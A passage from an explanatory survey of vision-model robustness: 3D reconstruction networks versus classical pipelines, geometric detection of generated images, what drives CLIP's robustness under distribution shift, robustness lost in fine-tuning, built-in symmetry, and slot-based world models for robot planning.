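That last result is typical of larger scenes. Pan and colleagues found that networks handle sparse photographs and plain surfaces better than classical methods do, but estimate camera positions much less accurately wherever the classical methods work. Adding images did not always improve the networks' output, and the networks could not reliably separate photographs of unconnected places or reject irrelevant ones. Schönberger, one of Pan's co-authors, also co-wrote the paper that introduced COLMAP, a classical method, but other researchers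 have found a similar gap in accuracy.

*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) compared reconstruction networks with classical pipelines on ETH3D, a standard collection of real scenes. The networks were much faster but significantly less accurate at thresholds as strict as 1 degree and 5 cm. Camera positions are often used to render a scene from new angles, and the classical pipelines usually gave better renderings than the networks, even when limited to 256 features.

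3D reconstruction networks lack consistency between views, especially on scenes outside their training data. *Refin3R* (2026) attributes this to the absence of explicit geometric constraints. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) reports that widely separated viewpoints cause errors beyond those in the parts of a surface that no camera captured.

More training data helps a great deal. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a successor to VGGT that trained on 18 million unlabelled videos as well as labelled data. Its errors fell steadily as the researchers enlarged the network from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and the labelled data from a few thousand sequences to over two million. On Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film, it scored 40.0 out of 100 for camera estimates at a strict error limit of 3 degrees, compared with 22.5 for an earlier method.

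Its remaining failures show how much such a network depends on its training scenes. The same paper reports that strong motion blur greatly lowers its accuracy, and that its output is sometimes unstable in offices with many monitors, which the researchers trace to noisy data early in training. Windows also cause errors, because their training labels conflict. Some rendered rooms have the outdoors painted on the window pane, so the correct depth is that of the glass. In other datasets, it is that of the buildings outside. A second view would show whether the scene is on the glass or beyond it, but the contradictory labels teach the network that either answer may be correct.

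Since each approach is strong where the other is weak, Pan and colleagues combined them in a program called GLUEMAP. It picks pairs of photographs that probably overlap and filters out pairs that only look alike. It then runs a network called π³ on each photograph and its neighbours, merges the small reconstructions, and finishes with bundle adjustment, using both SIFT matches and points from the network. They report that it had the best average rank on each of five datasets and that it can handle tens of thousands of images. The networks alone can handle several hundred.

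### Shapes from noise

A classical pipeline can also fail in a way its user notices, because it finds no matches and registers no cameras. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, tested what happens when the photographs don't belong together. Their benchmark, SysCON3D, has 287 sets of 3 to 21 images. In 63 sets, all the images show one scene. The others include one foreign image, mix scenes, or have some or all of their images replaced by random noise. The researchers also tested copies of a single image.

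VGGT, DUSt3R and two related networks could produce dense 3D shapes from unrelated scenes, repeated images and pure noise, which contains no scene to reconstruct. The repeated images are the least damning case, because VGGT is designed to accept a single photograph and can reasonably output the depth it estimates from one view. But identical images contain no parallax, so the result should not be taken as confirmed by several views.

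This matters because other researchers use these networks to measure the 3D consistency of images. A score called MEt3R reconstructs each pair of images in a set with DUSt3R or a similar network and measures how well the images agree. It can rate unrelated images as consistent. Paul and colleagues instead built scores from COLMAP's matches and failures, and these correlated with people's judgements up to four times as strongly.

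Even one irrelevant photograph among the inputs can spoil a reconstruction. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) reports that such images badly degrade VGGT's reconstruction of the other views. The paper also found signs that VGGT distinguishes them internally, since its second-to-last layer gave them unusual attention and its last layer suppressed them, too late to prevent the damage. Using this signal to remove the images made reconstructions much more reliable. Like the vision-language model whose representation held the number of a dog's legs, VGGT contained information that its output didn't reflect.

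### Perspective and shadows in generated pictures

Image generators learn from photographs that obey the laws of projection, but without being given camera parameters or depths. Parallel edges in a scene, such as the two sides of a corridor, converge on one vanishing point in a photograph. For a single light source, the lines that join points on objects to their shadows also meet at one point. A generator has to keep distant parts of a picture consistent to satisfy either rule.

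In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested image generators by trying to distinguish their pictures from real photographs using geometry alone. They trained three classifiers, none of which received the picture itself. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the line segments, and the third a map of estimated perspective. For a hard test, they kept only pictures on which an ordinary classifier, given the pixels, did no better than chance.

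The table gives the probability that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Hard test pictures | Classifier that used pixels | Classifier that used geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.51 | 0.82 (lines) |
| Outdoor | 0.51 | 0.84 (perspective) |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.80 (perspective or shadows) |

The geometric classifiers were trained only on pictures from Kandinsky 3, but they also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, though not DeepFloyd. Among hard indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective classifiers each detected about 87% and the shadow classifier detected 65%. Only 2% were missed by all three.

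Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the generators can't reliably reproduce projective geometry. The classifiers' scores show only that lines, shadows and perspective are distributed differently in generated pictures. A generator that favoured frontal views of rooms, for example, could be easy to detect even if its pictures obeyed the laws of projection, and the researchers found that simple statistics of the cues beat chance. Their better evidence is a set of examples in which the classifiers responded most strongly to visible errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lamps.

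All of these generators date from 2023 or early 2024, so the detection rates don't apply to the image generators of late 2026. More recent systems that generate new views of a scene must also produce pictures that satisfy the epipolar constraint with one another. Paul and colleagues note that such views can each look plausible without fitting together as one scene.

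## Why do some models hold up better than others?

CLIP was far more accurate than earlier classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images, but it differed from them in several ways. It was trained on more images from different sources, and it learned from captions instead of category labels. Researchers have since varied these factors separately. They have also tested whether augmentation, fine-tuning and built-in structure explain why some models hold up better than others.

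### How much CLIP gained

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compared accuracy on ImageNet with average accuracy on seven datasets with natural shifts, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted datasets as on ImageNet. CLIP classified pictures "zero-shot", by comparing them with written category names without training on ImageNet's labels, which reduced the gap between the two accuracies by up to 75%.

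One possible reason is that a model never fitted to ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" tested this by fitting a classifier to CLIP's representation with ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Most of the classifier's gain was therefore specific to the way people collected ImageNet.

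The paper also reported that CLIP correctly classified only 88% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and did worse than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. CLIP's training set contained almost no similar images. The paper concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models outside natural shifts.

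### Captions, training method or images?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, which is its accuracy under shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. These were the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the written category names used in testing, and contrastive learning, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions. The number of images alone was already an unlikely cause, because Taori and colleagues had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

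To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained ResNet-50 models on these photographs, some with the captions and CLIP's method and others with category labels. The two kinds of model had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the caption model OpenAI's trained CLIP text encoder made it more accurate but no more robust. The best caption model classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly and the label model 48.7%, so this comparison assumes that effective robustness is a fair measure between models of very different accuracy.

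The next experiment instead removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs on which CLIP did become more robust. The researchers started from a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It classified 35.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

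The last two candidate explanations, the wording of category names and contrastive training, did no better. Trying over a hundred wordings changed CLIP's accuracy, but increased effective robustness by no more than mixing in random guesses would. Self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive and similar methods showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that captions help indirectly, because they let people assemble a varied collection of images without labelling them.

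Some of the apparent benefit of varied training data may come from how robustness was measured. Fang and colleagues used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test, and Shi and colleagues later showed that this makes models trained on other images look more robust than they are. This problem doesn't affect the finding that captions add no robustness when the photographs are the same, since both models in that comparison trained on ImageNet's own pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern in a wider set of models. CLIP models trained on six different web collections were robust to shifts from ImageNet, while those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not.

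### Taking the sketches out

If the training images matter most, they may help by resembling the test images. The web contains plenty of sketches, so CLIP may have trained on pictures much like those in ImageNet-Sketch. The original CLIP paper found that outright duplicates rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points, but similar pictures that aren't duplicates can still help.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their representations in a CLIP model. For each test picture, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so the test pictures were no more similar to the remaining LAION images than to ImageNet. They then trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images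 and compared it with one trained on the full set. Both training sets included ImageNet's photographs.

A CLIP model trained on data pruned against ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8% on that test set, 5.4 points below the model trained on the full data. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the pruned-data model kept roughly 31 points of the full model's 36-point lead. When the researchers pruned against all six test sets at once, accuracy on four of them changed by less than 1.3 points. They concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

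They also pointed out a gap in their argument, since a model trained without sketches of dogs might still learn to recognise them by combining sketches of cats and teapots with photographs of dogs. The networks that Madan and colleagues tested did something similar when they recognised unseen combinations of object and viewpoint.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed that gap by removing the whole style. They counted pictures that keep fine texture as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics that flatten or simplify it as renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to sort the rest, and set the classifiers' thresholds high enough that about 98% of the pictures put in each group belonged there. This gave 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least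 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's pruning were renditions.

They then trained one CLIP model on the 57 million natural pictures and another on 57 million random LAION pictures. The table puts the two studies side by side:

| Images removed from training | Test | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million that resembled the test sketches more than ImageNet does | ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% |
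| 5.7 million that resembled ImageNet-R more than ImageNet does | ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Renditions and doubtful cases, replaced by natural pictures | Average of seven sets of renditions | 39.6% | 17.8% |

The model trained without renditions was slightly better on natural test pictures (39.7% against 37.0%), so it wasn't simply a worse model. Replacing 13 million of its training pictures with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8%.

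Training on more pictures did not close the gap. At every training set size tested, from 4 to 57 million pictures, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as the one trained on a random mixture. Extra natural pictures slightly reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions, but adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures.

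The claim that scale brings generalisation therefore holds only in a weaker form. A larger collection helps mostly because it includes more kinds of picture, and a model that has learned a style can recognise objects it has seldom seen in that style. There is much less evidence that it can handle a style absent from its training data. The result also covers only one kind of shift. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the model trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness as the others. That could be real generalisation, or the training photographs from the web could already include the odd angles and cluttered rooms in these tests. Telling the two apart would require removing those photographs from the training data.

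### Two billion images, or better use of 14 million

*ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested five vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16). All five trained last on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the table shows what each trained on before that. The AugReg recipe combines data augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture) with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million labelled pictures.

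| Earlier training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with AugReg | 79.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 81.8% | 32.0% | 47.3% | 35.8% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 84.5% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 66.5% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 85.3% | 47.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 62.6% |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion captioned images | 85.5% | 41.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% | 63.0% |

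AugReg raised accuracy on every shifted set by 7 to 11 points without new photographs. Part of that gain is expected, given its higher accuracy on ImageNet. Part of the gain on ImageNet-C also comes from training on images altered with some of the corruptions in the test, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

LAION-2B has about 140 times as many images as ImageNet-21K. Compared with the AugReg model trained on ImageNet-21K, the LAION-2B model was 12 points better on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but slightly worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. This fits the results from removing renditions, since the large gains came on the tests whose style is common on the web. However, the last two models also learned from captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

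Augmentation works by breaking a link between a cue and the answer. Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds at random, and Geirhos and colleagues repainted photographs to change their textures. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the link had been useful.

Rendering scenes lets an engineer vary more factors independently at once, including some that editing a finished photograph cannot change, such as the position of a lamp. But each added factor multiplies the number of combinations, so the same number of renders covers a smaller share of them. Ten objects, ten viewpoints, five lamps and five backgrounds make 2,500 scenes, and 1,000 random renders cover about a third of them. Adding ten floor materials makes 25,000 scenes, and 1,000 renders cover about 4%. Random choice still makes each factor independent of the others, so the floor does not help a network identify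 a chair. However, Madan and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations depends on how many combinations the training covers, so independence alone may not be enough.

Engineers can only vary training images in ways they have thought of. Taori and colleagues found that training on artificial corruptions did little to improve accuracy under natural shifts.

### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

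People rarely use a foundation model exactly as it comes. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for their own task. Hwang and colleagues tested what this does to robustness on eight sets of shifted ImageNet images, such as sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each set. If A(j) is a model's accuracy on set j before fine-tuning and Aᵢ(j) its accuracy after fine-tuning on set i, the score for set i is

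RIᵢ = average over the other seven sets j of [Aᵢ(j) − A(j)]

The table gives the average of this score over all eight sets, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet, AugReg | ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-21K, AugReg | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | +1.3 | −0.1 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Train the last layer only | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Average the weights of two models | +3.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
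| Average the weights of four models | +3.9 | +2.7 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model's average accuracy on shifted images fell from about 60% to 22%, while the model trained only on ImageNet stayed just above 40%. Models that start higher can fall further, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started almost as high and lost only 5.5 points.

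Hwang and colleagues also found that the large models were not simply memorising the new images, since they learned the new sets more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg. The size of the new set mattered a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on a few ImageNet photographs per category, it lost accuracy even on ImageNet, and changing the learning rate or the length of training did not prevent this. This effect of set size helps reconcile the result with *Interpreting CLIP*, where CLIP models fine-tuned on all of ImageNet became less robust but remained clearly more robust than ordinary networks. No one has yet explained why the largest collections produce the most fragile models.

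Weight averaging is a remedy that needs no new images. The two-model version, called WiSE-FT, mixes each weight before fine-tuning (θ₀) with the same weight afterwards (θ₁):

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

where a is between 0 and 1. The four-model version takes equal parts of the original model, the ordinary fine-tuned one, and two that learned under a penalty for straying from the original. Averaging turned fine-tuning into a small gain for the three models trained on labelled images. For the two trained on captions, it recovered about half of the loss. Training only the last layer cost them far less, but that method tends to learn the new task less well.

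### Symmetry

A network f is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming its input changes its output in a matching way:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

A network f is equivariant to a transformation T if changing the input x by T changes the output in a corresponding way, T′, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x). For example, if T moves a picture ten pixels to the right, T′ moves the map of internal values by the same amount. The network is invariant if the output doesn't change at all, so that f(Tx) = f(x). Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by design, but once the network discards some of its values, a one-pixel shift can change its answer.

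Engineers can also build in other symmetries. Let R turn a picture by 90 degrees, and average a classifier's scores over the four possible turns:

g(x) = [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)] / 4

The function g adds up f's scores for the picture in four orientations, each a quarter turn apart. Giving the picture a quarter turn only changes the order of those scores, because four quarter turns bring it back to where it started. So g gives the same answer for all four orientations, whatever f learned and however few sideways photographs it trained on. Augmenting the training data with turned pictures encourages this behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

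The guarantee can reduce accuracy, as the shaded discs show. Turning a disc with a bright top upside down gives a disc with a bright bottom, so g must give both the same answer. If bumps and dents are equally common, g is right half the time. The rule that light comes from above is right 90% of the time in the training scenes and 30% of the time in the theatre with footlights. The symmetric network is more accurate in the theatre but much less accurate in the training scenes, because it ignores the direction of the light along with the orientation of the picture.

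A built-in symmetry also covers only the change it describes. A network that is invariant to rotation has no special protection against new textures or lighting of a different colour, and nobody has a formula for putting the same cow on a different background. VGGT learned to match points across views without having two-camera geometry built in.

### Object slots and robot planning

Slots are a looser kind of built-in structure. The network has to describe a scene with a few separate sets of numbers, called slots, which compete to account for parts of the picture, so each should end up representing one object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps under shift by comparing three world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. To choose actions, a planner uses a model to predict the outcomes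 of 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with predicted outcomes closest to the goal, and repeats this 30 times.

- SlotContrast-WM groups the features of DINOv3 into three or four slots and predicts how the slots will change.
- DINO-WM predicts the features of DINOv2 directly, patch by patch, without slots.
- LeWM learns everything from the robot recordings and describes each frame with a single set of numbers.

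The first two models keep the DINO network frozen, so robot training doesn't alter it. The two simulated tasks are PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and OGBench-Cube, where an arm moves a cube. Each model trained on scenes with one appearance and was then tested on new colours, sizes, shapes, camera angles and lighting, changed one at a time.

Under new object colours in PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. All three did poorly with a new background colour. On the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. When the background colour or camera angle changed, LeWM fell almost to 48%, the success rate of random actions. The cube task is a weak test because random actions succeed so often.

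Every model failed when an object's shape changed, for example when a square or an L replaced the T-shaped block. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that a new shape moves differently when pushed, and the models had learned only how the T moves. That is plausible, but a new shape also looks different, and the success rates alone don't separate errors in locating the block from errors in predicting its motion.

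The results support pretraining more than slots. Both models with frozen DINO features held up when appearance changed, and slots added only a modest advantage in one task. That advantage may not come from the slots, since the slot model used the newer DINOv3 and the other used DINOv2. LeWM was trained differently from both and also compresses each frame into a single representation, so its collapse can't be attributed to the lack of pretraining alone. The experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence for DINOv3, because success rates depend on the planner and the prediction network as well as the features.

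Slots did matter in familiar scenes. On PushT, the planner succeeded more often when the slots separated the objects more cleanly (a correlation of 0.96). An older slot method that blurred objects into the background reached 74.7% success, against 84.7% for the new one.

### Repainting what the robot's camera records

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, imposed a much stricter structure by hand. A segmentation model, SAM3, finds the robot and the target object in each camera image. A program then paints each in a fixed colour on a black background, and a small policy learns to act from these simplified pictures. These are success rates in simulation, where "changed" means an appearance absent from training:

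| Task | What changed | Camera image, usual | Camera image, changed | Repainted, usual | Repainted, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Colour of the cube | 98.7% | 62.9% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| Lift a cube | Colour of the table | 98.7% | 18.4% | 98.7% | 90.7% |
| Grasp a Lego piece | Clutter around it | 98.0% | 15.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Close a microwave | Colour of the table | 80.7% | 9.8% | 86.7% | 83.6% |

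In a test where a real robot arm had to close a cabinet, the success rate of the policy that used camera images fell from 85.0% to 45.0% and 48.3% in two changed settings. The success rate of a version that also used estimated depth fell from 81.7% to 78.3% and 75.0%.

The repainting assumes that only the shape and position of the robot and the target matter. When that is true, the policy can't learn a shortcut from the table's colour, because its input doesn't include that colour. In a task such as picking ripe fruit, repainting would remove the colour needed to tell which fruit is ripe. The method also depends on SAM3 finding the right objects in unfamiliar scenes, an ability that comes from its large training set. The researchers adapted SAM3 further where needed, using only images from the familiar setting.

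### The case for more data and the case for more structure

Fang and colleagues argue that the training distribution is central to coping with real shifts, and that researchers have neglected dataset design. The strongest support is that changing the training images affected how well models coped, while large changes in method on the same images did not. Miller and colleagues also found that very different architectures fall on the same line when accuracy on shifted images is plotted against accuracy on the original distribution. On this view, a model that fails on sketches should be trained on sketches.

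This position doesn't easily explain the rendition experiments, where a fourteenfold increase in photographs did not narrow the gap on renditions. It also doesn't predict that the models with the most varied training would lose the most in fine-tuning. Its supporters can answer that the failures came from conditions the data did not cover, and they may be right. But the claim is hard to test if coverage is inferred from whether a model succeeds. The two studies led by Mayilvahanan avoided this problem by removing the condition from training first.

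The argument for structure is that the world consists of objects that can appear in new combinations, so a model that represents objects separately should cope with combinations it never trained on. Nazirjonov and colleagues tried slots for this reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2024 study is about data, but they end it by asking researchers to make unfamiliar styles a central test again for architectures and the assumptions built into them.

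Supporters of built-in structure can't easily explain why it has added so little once a model has good pretrained features. DINO-WM, which has no slots, was nearly as robust as the slot model, whose slots were built from DINOv3's features. The slot model also failed on new shapes, where separating a scene into objects should help. Supporters could reply that slots were the wrong structure for that test because they separate objects without representing how they push one another. One way to settle this would be to train a plain model on blocks of many shapes, train another with a built-in contact rule on only the T-shaped block, and test both on a shape neither saw in training.
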